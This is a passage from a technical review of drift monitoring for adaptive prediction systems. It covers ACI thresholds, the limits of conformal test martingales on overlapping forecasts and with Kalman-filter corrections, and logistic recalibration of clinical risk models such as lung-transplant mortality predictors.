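This is the running count used to prove ACI's long-run guarantee, with the threshold in place of the level. The number of excess misses therefore equals the distance the threshold has moved divided by the step size η.

Atarmla considers a fault that adds a fixed amount δ to every score, and compares two copies of the system that serve the same patients, one with the fault and one without. If we subtract δ from the faulty copy's scores and threshold, both copies apply the same rule to the same scores, but the faulty copy's threshold starts δ lower. Most scores are misses for both copies or for neither, and these move both thresholds by the same amount. A score that lands between the thresholds is a miss for the faulty copy alone. That copy's threshold rises by 0.9η while the other falls by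 0.1η, so the gap shrinks by η. After about δ/η of these extra misses, the gap is smaller than one step and stays that small.

A jump of 2 therefore causes 40 extra misses when η = 0.05. If the jump is not a whole number of steps, the total can vary by one. In Atarmla's simulations, a jump of 0.53 caused 10 or 11. The total doesn't depend on the distribution of the noise, the target miss rate or, once the threshold has caught up, how long the fault lasts.

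The same sum applies when errors grow by half. In the earlier example with normal errors, ACI needed about 17 extra misses to catch up, and the threshold form with η = 0.05 needs about 16. For larger changes the two versions differ:

| Size of errors after the change | Extra misses, ACI with γ = 0.005 | Extra misses, threshold form with η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter larger | 12 | 8 |
| Half as large again | 17 | 16 |
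| Twice as large | 20 | 33 |
| Three times as large | 20 | 66 |

ACI's level can hardly fall below zero, so its total number of extra misses stops at about 20. A model whose errors triple produces only about three more extra misses than one whose errors grow by half. The rest of the increase in error shows up as very large or infinite prediction sets.

### Slow drift spreads the same misses thinly

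If the scores rise by c with every outcome, the threshold must also rise by c per outcome on average to keep up. Each excess miss adds η to the threshold, so the miss rate settles at α + c/η. With η = 0.05, a slope of 0.001 raises the miss rate from 10% to 12%, and Atarmla's simulations gave the same figure. The rate stays at 12% whether the scores have risen by 1 or by 100.

The correction fails only if the drift is fast. A miss raises the threshold by 0.9η, or 0.045, the largest increase possible in one step. With a slope of 0.04, the miss rate is 90%. At slopes of 0.045 or more, the threshold can't keep pace and the miss rate goes to 100%.

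A ramp and a jump to the same height cause the same total number of extra misses. At a slope of 0.001, the scores take 8,000 outcomes to rise by 8, with about 160 extra misses scattered among them. A sudden jump of 8 produces the same 160 in a much shorter time. Atarmla shows the difference in one pair of simulations, using normal noise with standard deviation 1. A jump of 4 pushed the recent miss rate to 26% before it returned to target, while a ramp that climbed to 8 never pushed it above 14%.

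Atarmla also tested how often a simple detector would catch such ramps. The detector raised an alarm when the miss rate over 400 outcomes was more than 4.5 percentage points above target. Ramps that added 1.6 points to the miss rate triggered an alarm in 3% of runs if they stopped at a height of 4 and in 12% if they continued to 16. For ramps that added 2.5 points, the figures were 40% and 97%. Longer ramps were caught more often because they gave the detector more windows in which the miss rate could exceed the limit by chance. Ramps that added 3.5 points triggered an alarm in every run at both heights. Detection therefore depended more on the speed of the drift than on its total size.

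### Why the miss rate fluctuates so little

That detector used the usual limit of three standard deviations, calculated for independent misses. This limit is too wide under a self-correcting threshold, because the corrections keep the running count of misses closer to its expected value than independent misses would.

The number of excess misses in any window equals the change in the threshold over that window, divided by η. On stable data the threshold stays close to its correct value, with a standard deviation of 0.11 when η = 0.05 and the scores are standard normal. Two values far apart in time are nearly independent, so their difference has a standard deviation of 0.16, which corresponds to 3.2 misses. This figure is the same for a window of 800 outcomes as for one of 80,000. If misses were independent, the standard deviation would be 8.5 misses in the first window and 85 in the second.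 The standard deviation of the miss rate therefore shrinks as 1/L, where L is the window length, instead of 1/√L. Measurements at two step sizes and six window lengths agreed with Atarmla's formula to within 3%.

One test compared the two kinds of band on windows of 800 outcomes. The correct band allowed 16 extra misses per window, and the wider band, which assumes independent misses, allowed about 25. A drift that adds 1.6 points to the miss rate produces about 13 extra misses per window, give or take 3. By chance, that count soon exceeds 16 but seldom exceeds 25. This is why the correct band detected the drift in all 40 runs and the wider band in only 12% of them. When the drift added 2 points, the wider band detected it in 97% of runs.

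The difference grows as the drift gets slower. With both bands set at three standard deviations, detecting a drift that adds one percentage point requires a window of about 960 outcomes with the correct band and 8,100 with the band for independent misses. For a drift that adds half a point, the windows are about 1,920 and 32,400 outcomes.

This also weakens a piece of evidence for ACI. Gibbs and Candès judged its coverage of stock volatility by plotting it beside simulated sequences of independent misses. They knew that ACI's updates make misses cluster less than independent ones would, and their theorem uses the independent case only as an upper bound. But independent misses are a lenient standard for judging the plots. Over their 500-day windows, three standard deviations for independent misses is 20 misses, and an ACI level that starts the window at 0.1 can produce at most 21 too many,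 however volatile the market. The comparison could therefore detect trouble mainly where the level had first climbed well above 0.1 in a calm period. That can happen, and it may explain why coverage swung so widely when they used raw errors as the score.

The figure of 3.2 misses assumes independent noise, and Atarmla tested it only on simulated normal noise. When real errors come in runs, the band has to be wider, as does the band for ACI's level. The variation still shrinks as 1/L as long as the threshold stays within a stable range.

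### Tolerated drift can conceal a fault

Some drift may not need to be detected. The potassium tool's errors may also grow because the hospital has begun to admit sicker patients, whose potassium is harder to predict. The tool is then working as designed, and the hospital may want the intervals to widen without an alarm.

Suppose the hospital tolerates any drift that moves the scores by at most v per outcome, up or down. Its alarm rule must then have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm under every such drift. Atarmla proves that a fault of up to twice that speed can escape detection, whatever rule the hospital uses, however long it waits and however large the fault becomes.

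The proof compares two cases, with v set to 0.001. In the first, a fault raises the scores by 0.002 per outcome while legitimate drift lowers them by 0.001, for a net rise of 0.001. In the second, there is no fault, and legitimate drift raises the scores by 0.001 per outcome. With the same noise, each possible sequence of scores has the same probability in both cases, so any rule that uses only the scores must raise an alarm equally often in both. The rule may raise an alarm at most 5% of the time in the second case, so it has at most a 5% chance of detecting the fault in the first.

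The argument covers any fault θ whose speed never exceeds 2v, even if it speeds up, slows down or reverses. Such a fault can be written as

θ = θ/2 − (−θ/2),

and both halves are drifts the hospital tolerates. More generally, the faults that can escape are all the differences between two tolerated drifts. No fault faster than 2v is such a difference.

Faster faults can still take a long time to detect. For normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, Atarmla shows that no rule's chance of detection can exceed its permitted false-alarm rate plus

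2Φ(d/2) − 1,

where d is the distance between the actual path of the scores and the nearest tolerated path (the square root of the summed squared differences). If the fault in the example moved at 0.0022 instead of 0.002, the best possible chance would be 18% after 200 outcomes and 53% after 500.

The theorem also applies to betting, because a wealth process must stay within its false-alarm limit under every tolerated drift. More calibration data doesn't avoid the theorem, because Atarmla's proof holds even when the original distribution is known perfectly. The ceiling that Kuang and Xia prove for a fixed calibration set, by contrast, comes from not knowing that distribution well enough.

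### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem describes the worst case. A fault slower than v can go undetected even without any other drift, because it looks like a tolerated drift. A fault between v and 2v goes undetected only if a legitimate drift happens to move fast enough in the opposite direction. A hospital that considers this unlikely may detect such faults quite often, but it can't guarantee that it will.

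Atarmla also argues that an adaptive threshold creates its own tolerance for drift. Suppose the hospital regards the system as normal while the long-run miss rate is within one percentage point of target. With a step size of η = 0.05, any drift of up to 0.0005 per outcome keeps it within that range. If every alarm rule must treat all such drifts as normal, faults of up to 0.001 per outcome can go undetected. Both speeds are proportional to the step size, so halving it halves them, but every sudden jump then causes twice as many misses.

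This second argument depends on the hospital deciding that slow drift is normal, but ACI adjusts to the drift without requiring that decision. At 20 outcomes a day, a drift of 0.0005 per outcome raises the threshold by 3.65 in a year, more than 30 times the standard deviation of its ordinary fluctuations. Anyone who plots the threshold will see it climb, but they can't tell from the scores whether the patients have become harder to predict or the tool has become worse.

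Testing against a frozen reference doesn't settle that either. It detects the climb, but it treats every shift as abnormal, as Atarmla points out, so it also raises an alarm for the sicker patients.

Atarmla cites experiments on simulated robots as an example of the same failure. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) added a steadily growing error to the robots' velocity readings and monitored how well a learned model predicted their next state. With three different kinds of detector, the detection rate rose from almost zero to almost 100% over a narrow range of drift speeds. The experiments match Atarmla's theory only loosely, because Hong's detectors compared prediction errors with a fixed baseline from the first 300 steps and had no adapting threshold. Each run also ended after 700 further steps, when a drift of 0.0003 per step had moved the readings by only 0.21, so the slowest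 drifts may have gone undetected simply because they were still small.

Hong also reports that none of the detectors detected an error that rose and fell in a wave, and concludes that periodic drift does not show up in the prediction errors. But the waves were much smaller than the ramps, never exceeding 0.5 at the highest setting, where a ramp would have reached 350.

When the error grew by 0.05 per step, a one-legged robot fell after 25 steps on average, before any detector had raised an alarm. The robot was already unstable and fell in about half the runs with almost no drift. Still, even a fixed baseline is of little use if the harm occurs before there is enough evidence to detect the drift.

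### Shifts that leave the scores unchanged

The drifts above all change the distribution of the scores. Some changes leave it the same, and neither an adaptive threshold nor a frozen one reveals them. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, proves the same for tests that bet on the ranks of scores. If the cases are independent and the scores have the same distribution before and after a change, every rank remains equally likely, so no betting strategy has a positive expected profit.

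Whether such a change is harmless depends on what the score measures. Hallberg Szabadváry's earlier *Conformal Blindness* (2026) gives a harmless example. In a simulation, an input and an outcome both had a mean of 0, and the score was the true probability density of the outcome given the input. After 10,000 cases the means jumped to 20 and 10, far from all the earlier cases, but the gambler's wealth did not grow. A much smaller jump, to 2 and 2, drove the wealth above 10^255. The larger jump had kept the relationship between input and outcome intact, so the prediction intervals were still valid and no wider than before.

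The absolute error, a more common score, can hide a harmful change because it ignores the direction of the error. Suppose the potassium tool's errors were evenly split between too high and too low, and a fault turned them all into underestimates of the same sizes. The scores would have the same distribution as before, so coverage, interval width, the adapted level and the number of frozen misses would not change. But misses with potassium above the interval, the danger the doctors are watching for, would double from 5% of patients to 10%. A plot of the signed errors would show the fault at once.

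Even more drift can go undetected when the score doesn't use the outcome at all. Hallberg Szabadváry trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits, with 92.6% accuracy, and used its confidence in its best guess as the score. Each digit in a test stream was then replaced with a handwritten letter, picked at random from the five whose scores were closest to the digit's. The test reacted to these letters just as it did to digits, although every answer the classifier could give was now wrong. Letters chosen without regard to their scores quickly set off the alarm.

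Matching the scores this closely took deliberate selection, and nobody has shown how often real drift comes close to such a match. An attacker who knows the score could create one on purpose. Tests on ranks can also miss drift that nobody designed to evade them. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran 50 such tests on a classifier when the mix of classes changed. Even when the tests included some data from before the change, only a small fraction detected a shift that reduced accuracy by more than 10%. The change came early in deployment, so the tests had few old cases to compare with the new ones.

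### Information that can break the tie

When scores climb slowly, the most obvious place to look is the inputs. One of the two tests in WATCH, the system of Prinster and colleagues, uses only the inputs. On the medical-spending data, it responded when the researchers changed the mix of cases and stayed low when they changed only the relationship between inputs and outcomes. If the potassium tool's threshold has risen for a year while its patients' ages, diagnoses and kidney function have stayed the same, a sicker population is an unlikely explanation. If the inputs have changed too, the cause is still unclear, because a fault may have developed at the same time. The inputs also leave out anything the hospital doesn't record.

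The same kind of test would have caught the large jump in *Conformal Blindness*, where a score based on each case's distance from the centre of the old data revealed the change. But running several tests makes each one slower to detect a change, because a hospital with two tests can allow each a false-alarm limit of only 2.5% if it wants to keep the overall limit at 5%. In theory, the best score for detecting a particular shift is the ratio of a case's probability after the shift to its probability before. Hallberg Szabadváry shows that this score has no blind spot for that shift, but the operator has to know beforehand what the shift will look like, and other changes can still go undetected.

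Staff can also check parts of the system against something that hasn't drifted. They can run last year's patient data through today's software, and if the predictions differ from the ones on file, the software or its settings have changed. The laboratory can measure a sample with a known potassium level, which would reveal a fault in the analyser that supplies the outcomes. Neither check depends on how sick the current patients are, so a legitimate drift can't hide a fault.

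Finally, the hospital can tolerate less drift. If admission records show that changes in the mix of patients could account for a drift of at most 0.0002 per outcome, the hospital has no reason to tolerate 0.001. With the lower tolerance, the fastest fault that can go undetected by every alarm rule falls from 0.002 to 0.0004 per outcome.

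## Whether an alarm can be trusted on a model that keeps adapting

The least demanding way to add a drift alarm to an adaptive system is to feed the alarm the errors that already drive the correction, because the operator then doesn't have to keep a second copy of the model. Han, Li and colleagues tested this design in *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) and found that the alarm missed a lasting change that the correction had absorbed, but also went off repeatedly on data that nobody had tampered with.

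Their correction was a filter that adjusts the forecasts themselves, whereas ACI adjusts the sets around them. But both use each error to make later errors or misses rarer, so an alarm based on the corrected output can detect only what remains after the correction. The false alarms came partly from forecasting many steps ahead, and *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2024) extends ACI to such forecasts. The exact figures would differ for ACI.

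### A filter and an alarm that share their errors

Han and colleagues used three frozen forecasting models, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5. At every time step, each model predicted the next 96 values of a public data series. Two of the five series covered oil temperatures in electrical transformers, and the other three covered weather, electricity use and road traffic.

A Kalman filter adjusts the model's forecast for each of the 96 steps ahead by multiplying it by one number and adding another. It revises these numbers after each error, and by more when their estimated uncertainty is higher. The score is the sum of the 96 squared errors, each divided by the variance the filter predicted. A conformal test martingale ranks each score among the last 250 and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20. The wealth then resets to 1, and the filter updates under different settings for the next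 50 steps.

Han and colleagues combined three models with five series, for 15 combinations, and ran most of them three times with different random numbers, for 45 runs in total. Runs of the same combination use the same recorded data, so the 45 runs are much weaker evidence than 45 separate data series would be.

### The correction hid the change

To simulate a lasting change, the researchers shifted every outcome by a fixed amount, about one standard deviation, from 60% of the way through each test series to its end. They then ran the same detector on the frozen model's errors and on the filter's. The detector is related to the wealth process, but it restarts its bets so that a long quiet period doesn't use up its wealth. It used one score in every 96.

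Within 960 steps of the shift, the detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs on the frozen model's errors and in none of the 45 runs on the filter's errors. It raised no alarms in the same period on copies of the data without the shift. When the shift was three times as large, the detector raised an alarm in all 45 runs on the frozen model's errors and still in none on the filter's.

The filter had adjusted too quickly. On the four series other than weather, its average score rose to between 1.6 and 5.5 times its normal level in the first 96 steps after the smaller shift, then fell to between 0.2 and 1.2 times normal in the next 96. A detector that reads one score in 96 therefore read at most one high score. The frozen model's scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their normal level for at least 2,000 steps. Atarmla calculates the same limit on the available evidence for an adaptive threshold,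 and here it is measured on real data with an artificial change.

Using every score didn't help detect the shift. A wealth process that used every score, run on the filter's errors, newly crossed its limit within 960 steps in 20–22% of runs both with and without the shift.

The frozen errors were also an imperfect guide. Of the 28 detections, 27 came from the three series of transformer temperatures and traffic, where the detector found the shift in all nine runs per series. It needed much longer on electricity use and weather. By the end of each series, it had raised an alarm in 43 of the 45 runs, but also in 8 of the 45 unshifted copies.

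### Alarms on every clean run

In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) ran three versions of the system on uncorrupted data, 45 runs each, and all 135 runs raised at least one false alarm. If the scores had been exchangeable, Ville's inequality would have limited the expected number of such runs to about seven. Half of the runs had their first alarm within 460 steps, and the number of alarms per run ranged from 18 to 1,340. On exchangeable synthetic scores, the alarm went off in at most 1 of 60 runs, so a coding error did not cause the false alarms.

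Han and Qu call a run "clean" if nobody had corrupted its outcomes. Weather and traffic change all the time, so some of the 135 runs may still have contained real drift. That means the figure is not a false-alarm rate in the ordinary sense. But an alarm that goes off in every run, with or without a fault, gives an operator no reason to investigate.

A stricter limit would not have fixed this. Han and colleagues replayed saved scores through the textbook version of the test, which ranks each score among all earlier ones and never resets its wealth. Even when they raised the limit from 20 to 100 million, 80 of 90 runs crossed it.

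One cause of the alarms was the filter's own learning. On synthetic data with no drift, the complete system raised alarms in all 60 runs because it was still estimating how noisy the outcomes were when monitoring began. As that estimate settled, the average score rose from about 90 to 96, and the test treated the rise as drift. Letting the filter learn for 2,000 steps instead of 500 before monitoring removed every alarm. A newly installed model can therefore trigger alarms even when there is no drift. On the real series, however, all 45 runs still raised alarms with the noise estimate fixed.

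### Overlapping forecasts

Suppose a model predicts electricity use for each of the next 96 hours and issues a new forecast every hour. The forecasts issued at noon and at one o'clock share 95 of their 96 outcomes, so one surprising hour raises 96 scores in a row. A gambler who treats each score as new evidence gets paid many times for the same surprise.

This breaks exchangeability even if the model is perfect and nothing drifts. Let η_t be the error at time t, independent from one time to the next, and σ² its variance. The score of the i-th forecast is

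s_i = (η_i² + η_{i+1}² + … + η_{i+95}²)/σ².

The correlation between two scores k steps apart is (96 − k)/96 for k up to 96, and zero beyond that. It is 0.99 for neighbours and 0.5 for scores 48 steps apart. The first score shares 95 terms with the second and none with the 97th, so the order of the scores carries information. If it carried none, every pair would be related in the same way.

To measure the effect, Han and colleagues simulated 60 runs of 20,000 steps in two versions. One drew fresh noise for every forecast, and the other cut overlapping stretches from a single path of noise, as happens with real outcomes. The versions were otherwise identical, and the scores used the true noise level, so no learning was involved. The textbook test crossed its limit in 2 or 3 of 60 runs with fresh noise, depending on how it broke ties, and in 58 or 59 with overlapping outcomes. Forecasts of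 24 and 192 steps gave nearly the same result.

The veterans' weekly risk score has this kind of overlap because each prediction covers 90 days, so one admission can count as an event in about 13 successive predictions for the same patient. The potassium tool avoids the problem as long as it predicts only the next day's value.

### What spacing the forecasts restores

Scores 96 steps apart share no outcomes, and Han and colleagues prove that they are independent in their simulation. A test that uses only every 96th score therefore regains its limit on false alarms over its whole run. About 1% of the spaced sequences raised a false alarm, compared with 74% of equally long blocks of consecutive scores.

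The proof doesn't cover a filter that is still learning, because each of its scores depends on all the outcomes it has learned from. Spacing out the scores still helped on the real series, cutting the share of sequences that crossed the limit from 63–67% to 3–4%. In live use, an alarm that checked only every 96th score went off in 10 or 11 of 45 clean runs instead of all 45. Much of that improvement came from giving the alarm far fewer chances to go off, since alarms per score checked fell by only 17% to 42%.

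Freezing the model doesn't remove the problem. With no filter, the frozen models' errors pushed the textbook test over its limit in all 45 runs, and in 26 of 45 when it read only every 96th score. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) helps explain why spacing out the scores may not be enough. For a stable series, the errors of the best linear forecast h steps ahead are uncorrelated once they are h steps apart. Errors can stay correlated for longer in practice, because real models are not the best possible and real series are not stable. A frozen reference gives a clearer signal of change, but its false-alarm limit still has to be checked on the data in question.

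Spacing also discards 95 scores out of 96. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) offers a way to keep them, which Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, apply to monthly forecasts up to a year ahead. For forecasts h steps ahead, h gamblers take turns, so each bets only on every h-th forecast. The operator averages the highest wealth each has reached so far and raises the alarm when that average reaches

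e × ln(h)/δ,

where e is about 2.718 and δ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. With δ = 0.05, the limit rises from 20 to about 135 for forecasts 12 months ahead and to about 248 for 96 steps.

Grob and colleagues found that one family of models was overconfident about US inflation around the financial crisis and about euro-area inflation after the pandemic. Tests on the whole period often missed such episodes, partly because errors in opposite directions can cancel. The method accounts for overlap between forecasts, but not for correlation that lasts longer than the forecast horizon. When Han and colleagues combined 96 gamblers in a similar way on the frozen models' clean errors, 41 of 45 runs still crossed the limit.

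### When an alarm changes the model

A false alarm that only sends a message takes up some of an engineer's time. In this system, each alarm also changed how the filter learned. A "soft reset" quadrupled the uncertainty in the filter's settings, so it followed new errors more closely. The assumed rate of change in conditions also rose for a while, by a factor of up to ten, and the filter used a fixed rate for forgetting old data. This response discarded no scores, unlike a planned reset of calibration data.

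On the weather series, errors rose briefly around step 18,536. The filter without an alarm stayed stable, but with the alarm and its full response, all six runs on TiRex and Chronos-2 diverged, meaning their average error passed 100 times that of a simple seasonal forecast. All six also diverged with the soft reset alone, but none did with only the faster assumed rate of change. Across 450 runs with clean and corrupted data, removing the soft reset cut divergences from 60 to one.

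Han and Qu traced the same event on TimesFM 2.5, which did not diverge. In the troubled period just before the event, the alarm went off every 5 to 10 steps, so the response never had time to fade. At the worst step, the squared error was about 12 times what it was without the alarm.

These runs gave the filter all 96 outcomes as soon as it had issued a forecast, which is impossible in real use. When the outcomes arrived 96 steps later, none of the clean weather runs diverged, but the alarm still made the forecasts worse. On TiRex, the average squared error was 0.50 to 0.53 with the full response and 0.29 without an alarm. The other two models also did worse with the alarm.

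Moving the alarm to the frozen model's errors did not settle how to respond. Han and colleagues tried two responses, each lasting 480 steps after an alarm. They ran them once with a temporary fault that corrupted the outcomes sent to the filter, and once with the lasting change. With delayed outcomes, the typical errors relative to a filter that kept adapting were:

| Response to the alarm | Corrupted outcomes | Lasting real change |
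|---|---|---|
| Stop updating the filter but keep using it | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Use the frozen model's forecasts | 0.70 | 1.99 |

Switching to the frozen model worked better when the outcomes were wrong, but doubled the error when the world had changed. The alarm looks the same in both cases, so a fixed rule can't distinguish them.

### When the frozen model forecasts better

An operator might accept an unreliable alarm if the correction were valuable enough. When outcomes arrived as soon as each forecast was issued, the filter beat the frozen model on 12 of 15 combinations. Under two realistic arrangements for receiving outcomes, it lost in 29 of 30 comparisons, and its squared error was typically 34% higher than the frozen model's in one and 60% higher in the other.

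The early outcomes revealed most of what had to be predicted. Han and colleagues calculated that knowing the value next to the one being predicted would remove 84% to 95% of the squared error on four of the series. The summaries of past errors that a real system could use removed at most 23%. A trial that reveals outcomes too early can therefore make a harmful correction look excellent.

After the lasting shift, the filter reduced the error to between 16% and 73% of the frozen model's outside the weather series, even with realistic outcomes. It was still a weak correction method. Another method, ORCA, reduced the error on all 12 combinations with delayed outcomes outside the weather series, typically by 5% to 29%. But ORCA's errors also pushed the textbook test over its limit in all 45 runs, so the alarm can be useless even when the correction works well.

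### Testing the adapted model against a promise

There is a case for monitoring the adapted model directly if the alarm tests only whether that model's average error rate exceeds the original model's by more than a tolerance. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas to do this for image classifiers that keep updating themselves. Correct labels are rarely available in use, so the method estimates a lower limit on the error rate from how uncertain the model is about each image.

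In the main tests, the alarm stayed silent on unchanged images and on satellite images, where the model's error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. It went off within 25 steps when the images had severe noise added. It also went off when a model had updated itself too aggressively and gave every image the same label.

This alarm is designed to stay silent when adaptation succeeds, so an operator who wants to detect drift that the model has adapted to needs another monitor. Its guarantee also assumes independent data, and overlapping forecasts are not independent. Checking that the model's uncertainty is a reasonable proxy for its errors requires labelled cases.

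### Checks before deployment

Han and Qu recommend that anyone who claims a false-alarm limit also publish the number of alarms on clean data. For the potassium tool, the manufacturer could replay a year in which the hospital found no fault, using the exact software it plans to install, and count the alarms. It could then shuffle the year's errors and replay them. If the alarm rarely goes off on the shuffled errors but often does on the originals, the code is sound, but the errors are correlated or drifting and the stated limit doesn't apply. When Han and colleagues shuffled the frozen models' errors over whole runs and let the filter learn from them again, the number of runs that crossed the limit fell from 45 of 45 to between 5 and 8.

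An alarm that never goes off would pass a test on clean data, so the manufacturer should also add a lasting shift of known size to the records and run the alarm on both the frozen model's errors and the corrected errors. If only the frozen model's errors set it off, the correction is hiding the change. The same replay shows whether the correction improves on the frozen model at all, provided that each outcome arrives with the same delay as it will in the hospital.

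Each automatic response needs its own test, on clean records as well as shifted ones, because testing the full response in Han and colleagues' system did not show which part did the damage. Until a response passes, the alarm should notify an engineer and leave the model unchanged.

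## What recalibration repairs in clinical risk models and what it leaves

Many clinical models give a risk instead of an interval, such as a 20% chance that a patient will die within a year of a lung transplant. When these risks stop matching outcomes, a hospital can recalibrate the model, which changes the stated risks but not how the model ranks patients. Like ACI, recalibration can restore agreement with outcomes while the underlying model gets worse. This matters because a stated risk may determine who gets a drug, an intensive-care bed or a donor organ.

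### A correction that keeps the order

The standard method, logistic recalibration, works with the logit of a risk p, which is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A risk of 20% means odds of 1 to 4 and a logit of −1.39. An analyst takes recent patients with known outcomes and finds the values of a and b for which the corrected risks p′ in

logit p′ = a + b × logit p

fit those outcomes best. Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes*, describe two versions. The simpler one keeps b at 1 and estimates only the intercept a, which multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. The other also estimates the slope b. A slope below 1 moves the risks closer together, and a slope above 1 spreads them out.

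Correcting a model's intercept does not change how it ranks patients, even when the correction is very large. In *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk*, the training data contained one patient with low blood sodium for every four without, but only about 0.11% of the older adults in the later test had the condition. Correcting for this difference divides the predicted odds by more than 200, and the paper notes that discrimination stays the same.

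This is because, with a positive slope b, the patient with the higher original risk always has the higher corrected risk. The C-statistic, the usual measure of discrimination, depends only on this order, so it can't change if all patients get the same correction. It is the chance that a random patient who has the outcome had a higher predicted risk than a random patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. For yes-or-no outcomes, many papers call it the AUC. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A slope of zero would give everyone the same risk, and a negative slope would reverse the order.

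### Two groups whose outcomes converge

Suppose a model divides 1,000 patients into two equal groups and gives one group a 10% risk of a complication and the other 40%. At first both figures are right. Later the outcomes converge, and 20% of the first group and 30% of the second have complications. Recalibration then gives a = −0.73 and b = 0.30:

| | Before the change | After it, with the old risks | After recalibration |
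|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk group: stated and actual risk | 10%, 10% | 10%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| High-risk group: stated and actual risk | 40%, 40% | 40%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| C-statistic | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The corrected risks are exactly right for both groups, but the model now ranks patients only slightly better than chance. An intercept-only update would not correct the risks. The average stated risk and the share of patients with complications are both 25% before and after the change, so the best intercept adjustment is zero.

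What the patients lose depends on how doctors use the risks. Decision curve analysis measures this with the net benefit,

(share of patients rightly treated) − (share wrongly treated) × t/(1 − t),

where t is the risk at which doctors start treatment. If t is 25%, treating one patient who would have had a complication is worth three unnecessary treatments. Before the change, treating the high-risk group reaches 20% of all patients rightly and 30% wrongly, for a net benefit of 20 − 30/3 = 10 per 100 patients. Afterwards it is 15 − 35/3 = 3.3, with or without recalibration. Two-thirds of the benefit has gone, although every stated risk is correct.

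Recalibration does help if doctors start treatment at a predicted risk of 35%. With the old risks, they keep treating a group whose actual risk is only 30%, and the net benefit is −3.8. With the corrected risks, they treat nobody, and the net benefit is zero. The correction prevents the harm but can't restore the net benefit of 3.8 that the model provided before the change.

### What the slope and intercept record

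The corrected risks hide the model's decline, but it shows in the slope, much as drift shows in the adapted level in ACI. A slope of 0.30 means that the differences between risk groups, in logits, are now less than a third as large as the model originally implied. In an external test of a model for repeat fractures, *Development and Validation of a Multivariable Prediction Model for Recurrent Osteoporotic Fractures* reports a slope of 0.464, which means that the predicted risks were too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients.

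The record is easy to misread if each update starts from the last one. After two updates, the logit of the corrected risk is

(a₂ + b₂a₁) + b₂b₁ × logit p,

so the slopes multiply. A slope of 0.95 looks unremarkable in any one quarter, but 20 such quarters leave a slope of 0.36 relative to the original model. The analyst should therefore also compare outcomes with the original model's risks, which serve as a frozen reference.

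The calibration slope can fall without any loss of discrimination. If a software fault doubled every logit, the slope would be 0.5, but patients would still be ranked in the same order, and recalibration would repair the model completely. Discrimination can also fall while the slope stays at 1. If the high-risk group shrinks from half of all patients to a tenth, and both groups keep their original risks, the C-statistic falls from 0.70 to 0.62 because fewer pairs of patients differ in risk.

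*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports a similar case in a cohort with more than 850,000 men at the one-year mark. During follow-up, the C-statistic for men fell from 0.845 to 0.814, while calibration got only slightly worse. The paper's explanation is that people at high risk had their events early and left the cohort, so those who remained were more alike.

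An analyst can also detect changes by testing whether the intercept differs from 0 and the slope from 1. *A Comparison of Methods to Detect Changes in Prediction Models* tried this on simulated data modelled on lung-transplant deaths. The test tended to detect changes sooner than refitting the model and comparing its coefficients. It worked best when the outcome became more or less common. Refitting did better when the effect of one of the ten predictors changed, probably because such a change barely moves the overall slope. Neither method did well when both changes happened together.

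### Calibration often fails first

Recalibration would usually be the right repair if stated risks usually became inaccurate while the ranking of patients held up. Much of the older evidence fits this pattern. Van Calster and colleagues, for example, report that kidney-injury models from US veterans' hospitals kept C-statistics of roughly 0.75 while their calibration drifted. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis on veterans' hospitals, compared seven kinds of model for kidney injury and for death within 30 days of admission. All seven kept their discrimination but lost calibration, though random forests and neural networks drifted less than regressions.

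In *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols*, Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020) used a statistical test to decide when and how much to update clinical risk models. This mostly led to occasional recalibration, which gave better-calibrated risks than either leaving the models alone or refitting them every year.

The same researchers also built a detector for calibration drift. According to the review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), the detector updates a calibration curve as outcomes arrive, raises an alarm when the error passes a limit, and then selects a recent stable stretch of data for recalibration. The review also describes a detector that avoids the wait for outcomes by estimating calibration from summaries of new patients' data, such as their average risk. Such a detector could easily miss a change in how outcomes depend on inputs.

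A change in calibration may also be too small to matter. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* covers models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium. Their C-statistics stayed stable over the years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but decision curves showed no loss of clinical usefulness.

### Recalibrating or refitting after lung transplants

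Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested five strategies on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. In the United States, a score based partly on such predictions helps determine who gets a donor lung. The researchers fitted the model to 2,853 transplants from 2007 to 2009, when 17.8% of patients died within a year. They then applied it to 10,948 transplants from 2010 to 2015, when 13.2% did.

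One strategy never changed the model. Two recalibrated it, and a fourth refitted all 15 of its coefficients. The fifth, a closed testing procedure, used statistical tests to choose between leaving the model alone, recalibrating it and refitting it. With updates every quarter, the results over the whole period were:

| Strategy | C-statistic | Brier score | Remaining calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
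| Never update | 0.603 | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Recalibrate the intercept | 0.605 | 0.113 | 0.76 |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | 0.601 | 0.113 | 0.77 |
| Closed testing procedure | 0.575 | 0.116 | 0.12 |
| Refit | 0.570 | 0.118 | 0.02 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. The remaining slope should be 1.

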